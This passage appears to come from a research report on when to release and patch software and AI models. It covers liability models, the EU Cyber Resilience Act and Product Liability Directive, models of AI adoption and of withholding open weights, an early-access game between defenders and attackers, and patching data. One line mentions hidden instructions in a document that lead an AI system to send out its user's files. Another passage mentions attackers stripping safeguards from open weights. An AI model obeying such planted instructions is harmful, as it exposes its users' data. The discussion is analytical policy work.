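Kim compares a market in which customers bear all losses from security breaches with one in which the seller covers those losses. Each customer has a number θ (theta) that measures both how much they gain from the program and how much they suffer from a breach. If the seller is not liable, a customer gets θ × (V − L(q)) − p, where L(q) is the expected loss at security level q and p is the price. If the seller is liable, the customer gets θ × V − p, and the seller pays L(q) on every copy it sells.

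If the seller serves the whole market, it has to set a price that even the least keen customer will accept. Call that customer's number θ₀. With the number of customers set to one, the seller's profits are

without liability: θ₀ × (V − L(q)) − C(q, V)

with liability: θ₀ × V − L(q) − C(q, V)

Without liability, a loss of one dollar takes θ₀ dollars off the price. With liability, it costs the seller exactly one dollar. Liability therefore improves security only if θ₀ is below 1. For a numerical case, let L be (1 − q)² and C be q². The seller without liability picks q = θ₀/(1 + θ₀), and the liable seller always picks 0.50. If θ₀ is 0.5, liability raises security from 0.33 to 0.50. If θ₀ is 2, it lowers security from 0.67 to 0.50. (Kim's formal proposition puts the direction the other way round, but the equations and the remark that follows them give the one told here.)

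These results depend largely on the rule that a liable seller pays every customer the same amount L(q), although a bank may lose many times what a corner shop does. If courts awarded each customer's actual loss, the seller would pay according to the average θ, which cannot be lower than that of the least keen customer. Liability would then always raise security in a fully served market. With a θ₀ of 2 and an average of 3, security in the example would be 0.75 instead of 0.67.

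Patching can improve both security and total welfare without anyone having to measure the damage, because a repair removes part of every customer's loss, whether the losses are alike or very unequal. This requires patches that are cheap for the seller to write or for customers to install.

Liability has its clearest advantage when customers underestimate the danger, where Kim finds that it raises both security and customers' gains. The dissertation also considers whether sellers would offer to share losses by contract. Neither a monopolist nor a planner has reason to do so if customers judge the risk correctly. If customers overestimate it enough, the monopolist will cover all losses, since the promise is worth more to them than it costs the seller. If they underestimate it, the seller offers nothing, even though these customers most need protection. A government can raise quality by making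 the seller bear part of the losses, provided that security spending prevents enough loss, whereas subsidies to customers lower quality.

In the same dissertation, insurance and protective software can remove a monopolist's incentive to secure its product. If customers can buy protection from another company for less than their expected loss, the monopolist does best by spending nothing on security. Improving the product would make the outside protection unnecessary, but the monopolist would charge the same price and have to pay for the improvement. Customers therefore pay for protection while the product remains insecure.

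### Full liability, partial liability and minimum standards

Full liability can also distort how a seller divides its security spending. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a market in which customers also invest in security. It finds that a seller liable for all damage spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage they cause. An emergency patch looks more like damage control than deterrence, so full liability might even encourage a firm to sell first and fix later. Lam finds that partial liability combined with a minimum standard can restore efficiency.

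Legislators can also make the seller pay for something other than the damage. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* compares liability for losses, liability for patching costs, and security standards. Under loss liability, the seller compensates users, partly or fully, for zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the seller pays some or all of users' costs of installing patches. The best share for the seller to pay depends on how likely zero-day attacks are and how large the losses could be. If such attacks are rare, making the seller pay the whole cost of patching can be best. If they are frequent and patches are expensive to install, patch liability achieves little, and a government standard for security investment can work better than either form of liability.

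A vendor may issue patches every month while a business customer, who must test each one, installs them every quarter. *Security Patch Management* examines what happens when these cycles do not match, and finds that sharing the costs of patching can align them and achieve the social optimum. Liability alone cannot do this unless the cycles already match. Customers delay patches partly because of their own costs, and making the seller pay damages does not reduce those costs.

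### A minimum standard: the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has recently adopted one law of each kind. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets a minimum standard for "products with digital elements" that businesses place on the EU market. These are hardware and software that connect to a device or a network. The regulation entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and nearly all its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

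A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and may not ship it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. After release, it must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must provide security updates without delay and free of charge, with a narrow exception for products made to order. Where feasible, it must separate these updates from those that add functions and install them automatically unless the user opts out. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

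A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Severe security incidents require a similar sequence, with the final report due a month after the fuller notice. These duties also cover products that were on sale before the rest of the regulation applies. The heaviest fines reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

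In the cost models, the support period sets a minimum time for which a seller must keep repairing its software. Its drafters may not have had in mind that it can also lead the seller to release earlier. If the law required the monopolist in the small model to spend $150,000 on repairs instead of $50,000, it would do best to release in week 2.2 instead of week 9.2, with twice as many faults. If customers bear the losses and the patches reach them, the earlier date is the social optimum. If outsiders bear a good part of the losses, the duty to repair improves the repairs but makes the release date worse.

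The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities discourages sellers from releasing software before it is fixed, but only when the fault is a security weakness. This regulation alone would not stop a seller from knowingly releasing a tax program that gives wrong totals. The ban could also reward sellers for not looking for vulnerabilities, which is presumably one reason the regulation also requires a risk assessment and regular tests.

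### A share of the losses: the Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while products already on sale stay under the old rules.

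The directive settles an old dispute by expressly counting software as a product, whether it is on the customer's device or reaches the customer through a network. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new one, that defense fails if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the matter was within the manufacturer's control.

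Anyone who suffers the damage can claim, including a bystander who never bought the product. In the small model, this makes the seller bear part of the outsiders' losses and moves its best date later. Compensation follows the actual loss and a seller cannot exclude its liability by contract, so these rules avoid the problem with uniform payments in Kim's model. Claimants who face great technical complexity may also get help with proof, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the product was defective.

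However, the directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognized harm to mental health; damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Only natural persons can claim. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive. The tax firm's customers therefore could not use it to recover a penalty or to claim for leaked bank records, though other laws may help them.

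The recitals, which explain how to read the directive, free the manufacturer from liability if the owner failed to install an update that the manufacturer supplied. This is fair to the manufacturer, but it encourages an earlier release. In Roy and Bagchi's example, when half of the copies take patches, releasing in week 21.5 gives the lowest total cost. A seller that does not pay for losses on copies whose owners ignored the patch has roughly the same costs as one whose patches reach everyone, so it would release around week 16.7. The earlier date is cheaper for the seller only because other people pay for those losses.

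### How the two laws treat AI models

Together, the laws resemble the combination of a minimum standard and partial liability that Lam recommends. How much of this combination applies to an AI model depends on how the developer delivers the model and whether it does so as a business.

The Cyber Resilience Act was written for products that people install or plug in. It covers remote data processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for the remote software and the product would lose one of its functions without it. The act therefore probably covers a phone app that sends questions to the same company's hosted model, along with that part of the service. It generally does not cover a model that people reach only through a web page, although other EU network security rules apply to cloud services. As a result, the developers who can patch most easily have the weakest duty to do so under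 this law.

Security weaknesses are also a small part of what can go wrong with a model. Hidden instructions in a document that make an AI system send out its user's files would plausibly count as an exploitable vulnerability, but false medical advice would not, however many people received it. AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk are treated as meeting its security requirements if they meet the corresponding ones in the Cyber Resilience Act.

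The Product Liability Directive reaches further into hosted AI. Its recitals mention AI systems as software and treat their providers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the court also assesses it up to the moment that control ends, which for a hosted model may be the day it is withdrawn, so the developer cannot rely on the model having been safe on the first day.

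Courts will probably have to settle two questions. The directive does not treat information as a product, so lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot's bad advice is information or the output of a defective program. Manufacturers also have a defense if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict it. AI developers often cannot predict how a model will behave on unusual inputs, and what the directive costs them will depend largely on whether courts accept this as the limit of knowledge or see it as a sign of too little testing.

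Both laws exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model's weights for anyone to use owes no updates or damages under either law. A company that builds those weights into a product it sells takes on the manufacturer's liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as its manufacturer. This may well include a firm that retrains an open model and sells the result.

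| Form of release | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Program or app sold for use on the customer's device | Applies | Applies |
| App that depends on its maker's hosted model | Probably applies to both parts | Applies |
| Hosted model reached only through a web page | Generally does not apply | Applies |
| Open weights published outside any business | Does not apply | Does not apply to the publisher |
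| Open weights published free by a company that earns money from related services | Depends on the licence and the business | Depends on the business |

The last row includes some of the most widely used open models, and it is the least settled. A free release can still count as commercial activity, because a company can earn money from it in other ways. The Cyber Resilience Act's exemptions and lighter duties also apply only to software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on. But many developers publish weights without the training code or under licences that forbid some uses. A file of weights may not even count as software, because the regulation defines software as computer code.

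If a court did hold such a company to the full duties, and the company published a corrected version, the directive's recitals would shift the losses from outdated copies to the people who chose not to update. A bystander hurt by one of those copies might then have no claim against the developer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

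## Models of AI release when use teaches and some harm is permanent

The software models assume that harm stops once the seller repairs the fault, and that testers can keep finding faults without anyone using the product. Neither assumption is safe for AI models, because some of their faults appear only when many people use them, and some of the damage outlasts any repair. Economists and computer scientists have begun to include both problems in models of release, but their advice differs sharply.

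### One possible fault and two periods

This example is original to this report. A developer has finished an AI model that would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, which would also cause damage of L in each period. One period of use reveals whether the fault exists. If the developer instead holds the model back for a period, the developer's tests have an 80 percent chance of finding the fault if it exists. Benefits and damage include those to everyone affected, so the best choice is the social optimum.

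A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it after the first period if the fault appears. Releasing now is then worth

(10 − 0.1L) + 0.9 × 10 = 19 − 0.1L

Waiting brings nothing in the first period. In 8 cases out of 100 the tests find the fault and the developer never releases. In the other 92 it releases, and in 2 of those the fault has slipped through:

0.92 × 10 − 0.02L = 9.2 − 0.02L

Releasing now is better as long as 0.08L is less than 9.8, so L must be below about 122.

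A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, so a faulty model does damage in both periods. Releasing now is worth 20 − 0.2L, while waiting is worth the same as before. Releasing now is better only if 0.18L < 10.8, or L < 60.

The expected damage in one period equals the benefit when L is 100. A hosted model with L at 110 therefore loses 1 on average in its first period, but releasing it at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, because use reveals the fault more reliably than tests do. With open weights and L at 80, an immediate release would do more good than harm on average, but it is worth only 4 and waiting is worth 7.6, so the developer should wait.

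Suppose the damage recurs in the second period even after the developer withdraws the model, as when the model has leaked private records that keep circulating. Withdrawal then prevents no damage, so the developer does better to leave the model running and keep the benefit. Releasing now is again worth 20 − 0.2L, and the threshold for the hosted model is also 60. (Switching the model off anyway would lose the benefit and lower the threshold to about 54.) Hosting raises the threshold to 122 only if withdrawing the model stops the harm.

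The thresholds also depend on how often the tests find the fault. At 95 percent, the threshold would fall to about 105 for a hosted model that can be withdrawn and to about 56 for open weights. At 60 percent, the figures would be 160 and 66. Weak tests therefore support releasing a hosted model early much more than they support publishing weights early.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if people can learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when they can reverse it. He was responding to calls for delay, including the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months.

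In a draft paper, Gans (2024) models a planner who chooses in what share x of possible uses to adopt AI in the first of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the harm appears in the first period with probability x, so adoption in half of the possible uses has a 50% chance of revealing it. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is harmless.

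If adoption is reversible and the second period counts as much as the first, the planner should release to everyone at once whenever

μ < 2b/(d + b)

and otherwise not release at all. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its proof gives the plus.) With the figures of the example, a benefit of 10 and a 10 percent chance of harm, immediate release is best for damage up to 190. Between 100 and 190 the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it teaches.

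If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts in the first period must continue in the second. The value of adopting a share x is then

(1 + x)(b − μd) + μ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. A larger x makes it likelier that the harm shows itself, but leaves fewer people, 1 − x, whom the warning can still protect. The term is greatest when half of the possible users have adopted and zero when all of them have. The best share works out at

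x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2μ(d − b))

which is 45/(L − 10) with the figures of the example. (The draft prints another formula, which does not follow from the value it sets out to maximise.) The planner should release to everyone if L is below 55, to half the users if L is 100, and to about 42 percent if L is 118. From about 119 it should release to nobody. An irreversible release can therefore be worth making in stages even when the expected damage exceeds the benefit, provided that the first stage is small enough to leave most people out.

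Gans assumes that any harm from a fully adopted technology always becomes apparent by the end of the first period. That assumption is optimistic for AI models, whose wrong answers often look plausible. If full use revealed the fault only half the time, the threshold of 190 for reversible release would drop to 130, by this reference's calculation. The threshold of 190 also depends on the planner acting on the warning at once and on harm ending when use does.

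If a government invests in cybersecurity or in tools against misinformation, harmful AI does less damage. Gans finds that such spending lowers the value of learning through reversible use, because the planner gains less from finding the harm early.

### When time reveals it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

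In their notation, Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technology, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N. The planner's belief that a disaster will ever come is μ, and λ is now the yearly rate at which it would arrive. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η (eta), ρ is now the yearly discount rate, α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ the damage it would do there. A sector should adopt when

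αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year. The right side is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. That loss is the old technology's output for all time plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Irreversibility enters through η. If η were zero, the right side would be zero and every sector would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

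Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, half the sectors could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and assume a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. It takes about 40 years until every sector should have adopted the new technology if that technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

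The faster technology should spread more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when misused and a future with high growth is worth so much that a short delay hardly matters. However, its first users should start sooner, in year 9 under the formula, compared with year 18 for the slower technology.

These dates depend heavily on the chosen figures. This reference's calculations with the same formula, changing one figure at a time, give the following times until full adoption:

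| Figures | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 43 years | 59 years |
| One sector in 20 cannot switch back, instead of one in two | 15 years | 24 years |
| Discount rate of 5%, instead of 4% | 36 years | 32 years |

In this example, raising the discount rate by one percentage point removes the paradox, because the faster technology then reaches full adoption first. In the published figures, the faster technology's growth rate is only 0.2 points below the discount rate, so the distant future counts very heavily. The general advice to adopt gradually holds under all these changes, but a date taken from the model is little help in deciding when to release anything.

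Acemoglu and Lensman also compare the planner with firms that bear only part of the damage. These firms adopt the technology too early, and sectors may adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, may profit from AI that spreads disinformation and harms democracy. A tax equal to the damage that a firm does not bear would correct this. In their example of such firms, a sector in the middle of the damage range with the slower technology should at first pay a tax of about 45 percent of its output, by this reference's calculation. Where a government cannot set a tax for each sector, they suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk is small enough.

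### Where the two arguments part

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". They defend this as a simplification that is not unreasonable, since people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is in wide use. In the working paper (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023), they add that they chose it partly to keep the mathematics tractable, and that in practice society may learn more from early adoption, or early adoption may raise the risk.

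In the two-period example, the best release policy depends heavily on what reveals the fault. The table gives the largest damage L at which immediate release to everyone is best under each assumption about what reveals it.

| What reveals the fault | Release can be withdrawn | Release cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Tests alone, which find it 80% of the time whether or not the model is out | 100 | 60 |
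| Use alone | 190 | 55, then a release to part of the users up to 119 |

If a planner learns only from tests and can withdraw the release, neither haste nor delay helps, because the tests continue either way. If the release is final, delay helps, because a later warning would be useless. Learning only from use sharply raises the threshold for a release that can be withdrawn. For a final release, it makes a planner who expects more good than harm more cautious, and one who expects more harm than good slightly bolder. Gans reports the same pattern in general terms.

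The right assumption for AI depends on the fault. Gans notes that tests before sale work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same after sale. They work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A school could test whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but not how students would study after five years of using one. By contrast, developers can test before release whether a model explains how to make a poison. Even for faults that appear only in use, Gans's case for speed is strong for a hosted model whose harm stops when it is withdrawn, but much weaker for open weights, which a developer cannot recall.

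### Who is delayed when a developer withholds the weights

The models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman have no separate attackers and defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint, separates those who would use an AI model to attack from those who would use it to defend. The model in question is dual-use, which means that it helps both, as when it finds weaknesses in software. A developer can choose among four policies:

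- controlled access, in which it hosts the model or admits only approved users;
- an early window, in which selected defenders get the model first and everyone gets the weights later;
- immediate open weights with safeguards built in;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from open weights, while casual ones mostly cannot. Withholding the weights delays only people who cannot get an equally good model another way. A state agency might steal the model, train another on its answers, or use a foreign one. A small hospital probably cannot do any of these.

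Let λ_S be the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, and λ_D the rate for ordinary defenders. If ρ is the discount rate, the discounted time that either group spends with the capability under restriction is

A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

The discounted time a group has the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it gets a substitute, so restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D. Commey calls this access inversion. With the starting figures, λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35, attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. Attackers then have the capability for about 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, compared with 2.86 for someone who has it from the first day.

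The proposition is simple arithmetic and does not show that release is better. Casual attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain almost the whole capability from a release. To rank the policies, Commey uses the welfare formula

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

For each policy r, b_r is the yearly benefit from access, and H_r is the yearly harm, which grows more than proportionally as attackers pull further ahead of defenders. The formula sums benefit minus harm over all future time, discounting later years. I_r is a one-time loss for irreversible effects, chiefly that a developer cannot recall copied weights. Ordinary misuse counts toward H_r. Controlled access can also cause an irreversible loss, for example if someone breaks into the provider, although Commey initially sets it to zero.

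A simpler version, in which harm rises in proportion, gives a tipping point. Let θ be the net loss from an open release if attackers had no substitutes, divided by the total harm they would do with the model from the first day. Open release beats control once λ_S exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). With ρ at 0.35, open release is better only if attackers would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average when θ is 0.5, or within about four months when θ is 0.9. A larger irreversible loss raises θ. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however easily attackers find substitutes.

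In the full version with the starting figures, the early window has the highest welfare, at −1.067, followed by open weights with safeguards at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and open weights with minimal restrictions at −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to Commey's two-year limit, and the paper warns against treating that length as a recommendation. Each of the four policies ranks first under some set of figures. Minimal restrictions do best when casual misuse is very rare, because safeguards then only hinder honest users. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes.

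Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the early window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4 percent).

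Nobody has measured two of the starting figures. Commey assumes that open weights with safeguards bring an extra benefit of 0.26 a year over controlled access, worth about 0.74 over all future time, and cause an irreversible loss of 0.38. This reference calculated from the published results how changing either figure would affect the ranking. If release brought no extra benefits, controlled access would beat all the other policies. If instead the irreversible loss were above about 0.73, controlled access would beat immediate open weights with safeguards, but the loss would have to reach about 1.1 before controlled access also beat the early window. The widest range that Commey tries stops at 0.90, so no loss within it makes permanent control the best policy when the other figures keep their starting values. Someone who thinks that a published model could help cause a catastrophe would choose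 a much larger loss and reach a different ranking.

How quickly attackers find substitutes is just as uncertain. Commey cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A year before, the gap was six to ten months. That suggests fast substitution, but test scores do not show when a particular group of criminals can mount an attack. Also, not everyone who can download an open-weight model can run it. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

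Commey also warns that a developer's ranking may differ from the social one in either direction. A company that earns money from subscriptions may restrict its model more than is good for defenders. One that wants its model to become a standard may publish the weights while other people bear the harm from misuse.

### Giving defenders the model first

The early window in Commey's model helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. With the starting figures, the chance of this is about 72 percent. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, the chance would be 11 percent even with a one-year window.

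*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, treats the window as a game in which a laboratory with a new AI model moves first, and a defender and an attacker respond. The laboratory chooses the number of weeks, W, for which only defenders may use the model, where W = 0 is a public release. It can also impose an embargo, under which both sides keep the previous model. The defender and attacker then compete for 48 weeks over a few software faults that neither has found yet.

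Each side attempts one step a week on one fault, with a probability of success that depends on which AI model it holds. The defender has to find the fault, write a patch, test it and send it out. The attacker has to find the fault and write a working exploit, a program that uses the fault to break in. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn what it repairs. Users gradually install the patch on every copy over nine weeks, a figure taken from industry data. Each week, the attacker does damage in proportion to the number of copies still exposed.

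The laboratory chooses W to maximise the defender's welfare minus a fixed cost for each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues find the best W by working backwards from the last week for each possible value.

Nobody has measured the success rates, so Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to estimate them while playing five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each persona was given benchmark results and the developers' own reports on five AI models, and estimated how often one attempt at each step would succeed. The average estimate for writing an exploit was 14 percent a week for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 percent for its successor, Claude Mythos Preview.

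A step with a 14 percent chance takes about seven weeks on average. The times below are the sums of the average times for each step in a single fault, calculated for this reference from the published estimates.

| AI models in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender sends out a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
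| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker's lead doubles if both sides move to the better model, but the defender finishes first if only the defender moves. In the full game, successive public releases from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raise the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leave the defender's welfare almost unchanged. When there are two faults, the best early-access window for the defender to use Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this window reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 times the damage from one fully exposed fault in one week.

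Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but the estimates matter at least as much. By the same calculation, at GPT-4o's rates the defender has a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker has an exploit after 39. The defender also finishes first with o4-mini. The attacker finishes first with the newer models only because the personas rated them much better at writing exploits.

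To test the result, the researchers drew new success rates at random around the estimates, 150 times for each of four changes from one AI model to the next. An early window was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. But they based the size of the random variation on the disagreement among five personas of a single language model, and the personas may share the same mistakes. The test therefore shows that the conclusion holds under small errors in the rates, but not that the rates are roughly right.

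Landolt and colleagues also chose the figure for the loss from delay, setting it at 0.05 a week, a twentieth of the damage that one exposed fault does in that time. They tried other values and found that the best window shrinks as this loss rises. They also assume that the laboratory counts the defender's losses in full. A laboratory that counted only a tenth of them would value the 24-week window at about 0.35 and lose 1.2 from the delay, so it would not choose that window unless a law or contract gave it a reason to.

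Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, though it does not show how long it should be.

The game also leaves out two ways a window can fail. Its attackers never obtain a substitute before the window closes. At the rate in Commey's starting figures, they would have about a 35 percent chance of finding one within the 24 weeks. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of about the same length for open-weight models. The game also stops after 48 weeks and has no term for a permanent loss, so its results are the same whether the public release in week 24 opens a hosted service, which the developer could still close, or publishes the weights.

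## Studies of software in use: whether fixes are made, installed and sound

Landolt and colleagues assume in their game that every copy of a program has the patch nine weeks after it comes out. On real networks, some copies never get it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that in 2025 about 9 percent of recorded instances of vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting had no prospect of early repair. A patch must also be made in the first place, and it must work. Most field data on these steps concern vulnerabilities, because each one usually gets a public number and a date. Other bugs, such as wrong tax totals, have no comparable register.

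### Whether sellers write the fix

Customers cannot hold a fault against a product until they hear of it, so a seller that alone knows about the fault can take its time. In the small market model, a firm spends too little on repairs when customers notice only part of their losses. Publishing a fault should therefore speed up its repair. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues measured this effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and from CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to sellers. Once a fault was public, the probability that the seller would release a patch at any given moment rose almost two and a half times.

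Suppose a seller has a 2 percent chance each day of finishing a patch for a secret fault. The patch then takes 50 days on average and has a 60 percent chance of being ready within 45 days, the time CERT normally allows before it publishes a fault. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 5 percent, the average wait falls to 20 days and the chance of a patch within 45 days rises to 90 percent.

Disclosure also informs attackers. If it cuts the wait for a patch to two-fifths of its former length, total harm falls only if the damage per day stays below two and a half times its former level, and the study measured how quickly sellers released patches, not the damage. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since people may publish a fault because they expect a patch soon or because the seller has been slow. Arora, Krishnan and their coauthors did find consistent results in a second public data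 set. They also found that open-source projects patched faster than sellers of closed software, and that severe faults got patches sooner.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that sellers were quicker to patch vulnerabilities that let an attacker read or alter data than those that let an attacker shut a service down. One reason may be that a leak, unlike an outage, cannot be undone. They also found that sellers patched faster under pressure from legislation, which gives some support to laws like the Cyber Resilience Act, although they studied earlier rules.

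Competition has a less consistent effect. Many products contain the same borrowed code, so a single fault can affect several sellers at once. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used differences in how many sellers shared a fault to estimate how competition affects the time a patch takes. Both rivals in the same market and firms in other markets that shared the fault affected that time. Firms in other markets matter because when a printer maker, for example, patches a fault it shares with a web server maker, attackers learn about the fault in both products, which endangers the web server maker's customers if its own patch comes later.

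*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found, by contrast, that web browser makers released security patches sooner from 2009 to 2018 when the market was more concentrated. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so their makers compete on quality rather than price. The result also fits *Sell First, Fix Later*, in which the cost of a patch is fixed, so a firm with more users has more to gain from each repair. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns the number of firms that share a fault, while Jo's concerns how firms divide a market.

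### How long copies stay unpatched

The best early measurement of patch installation is *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), which followed 1,593 vulnerabilities on 8.4 million Windows computers using data from Symantec's security software. The vulnerabilities were in ten popular programs, including four browsers, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word. In the median case, at most 14 percent of the vulnerable computers had been patched when an exploit became available. Patching rates were higher for programs that updated themselves. Some computers also had two programs that contained the same faulty code, and their owners often patched only one.

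The newest figures cover organizations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and security teams treat fixing these as their most urgent work. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, uses the list in its yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covered more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reported that they fully patched only 26 percent of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43.

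Part of the data came from Qualys, a company that scans its customers' computers for vulnerabilities and employs Abbasi. Qualys contributed more than a billion records from four yearly editions of the study. It counts instances, so one vulnerability on 300 computers makes 300 instances, and it counts how many remain open in the weeks after CISA lists the vulnerability. The share for 2022 and the number for 2024 in this table follow from Abbasi's totals:

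| Year | Instances of listed vulnerabilities | Still open after 28 days | Number still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 45% | 31 million |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 27% | about 80 million |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 35% | 184 million |

Organizations repaired a larger share of instances in 2025 than in 2022 but left six times as many open. Abbasi concludes that the workload has grown beyond what defenders can handle, even though they have not slowed down. However, the counts in the table may also depend on how many computers Qualys scans, so they cannot show how much more work a typical firm has. Verizon's study gives some independent support, because the median number of listed vulnerabilities that an organization had to patch also rose from 11.

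Abbasi reports a median of 9 days from detection to repair, and Verizon reports 43 days. The two probably measure different things. A hospital with 200 computers may patch half of them in nine days, then spend another five weeks on a scanner that staff aren't allowed to switch off and on laptops that are rarely in the building. The vulnerability counts as fully patched only when the last computer is done, and until then an attacker can exploit any that remain unpatched.

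In 2025, some organizations repaired 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities that CISA had not yet listed. That was 30 percent more than the year before, but these early repairs fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent of all instances. Abbasi recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells, as the only way to catch up. Qualys's customers pay for scans and presumably patch faster than organizations that do not.

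In the worked example with partial reach, a seller who counted on reaching every copy lost money unless more than 54 percent of copies received its patches. The 65 percent of instances that organizations repaired within 28 days in 2025 exceeds that threshold. But that figure covers the vulnerabilities that get the most attention, and it averages over large differences between products. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a famous 2014 vulnerability in software that encrypts web traffic, 3 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable.

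### How soon attackers arrive

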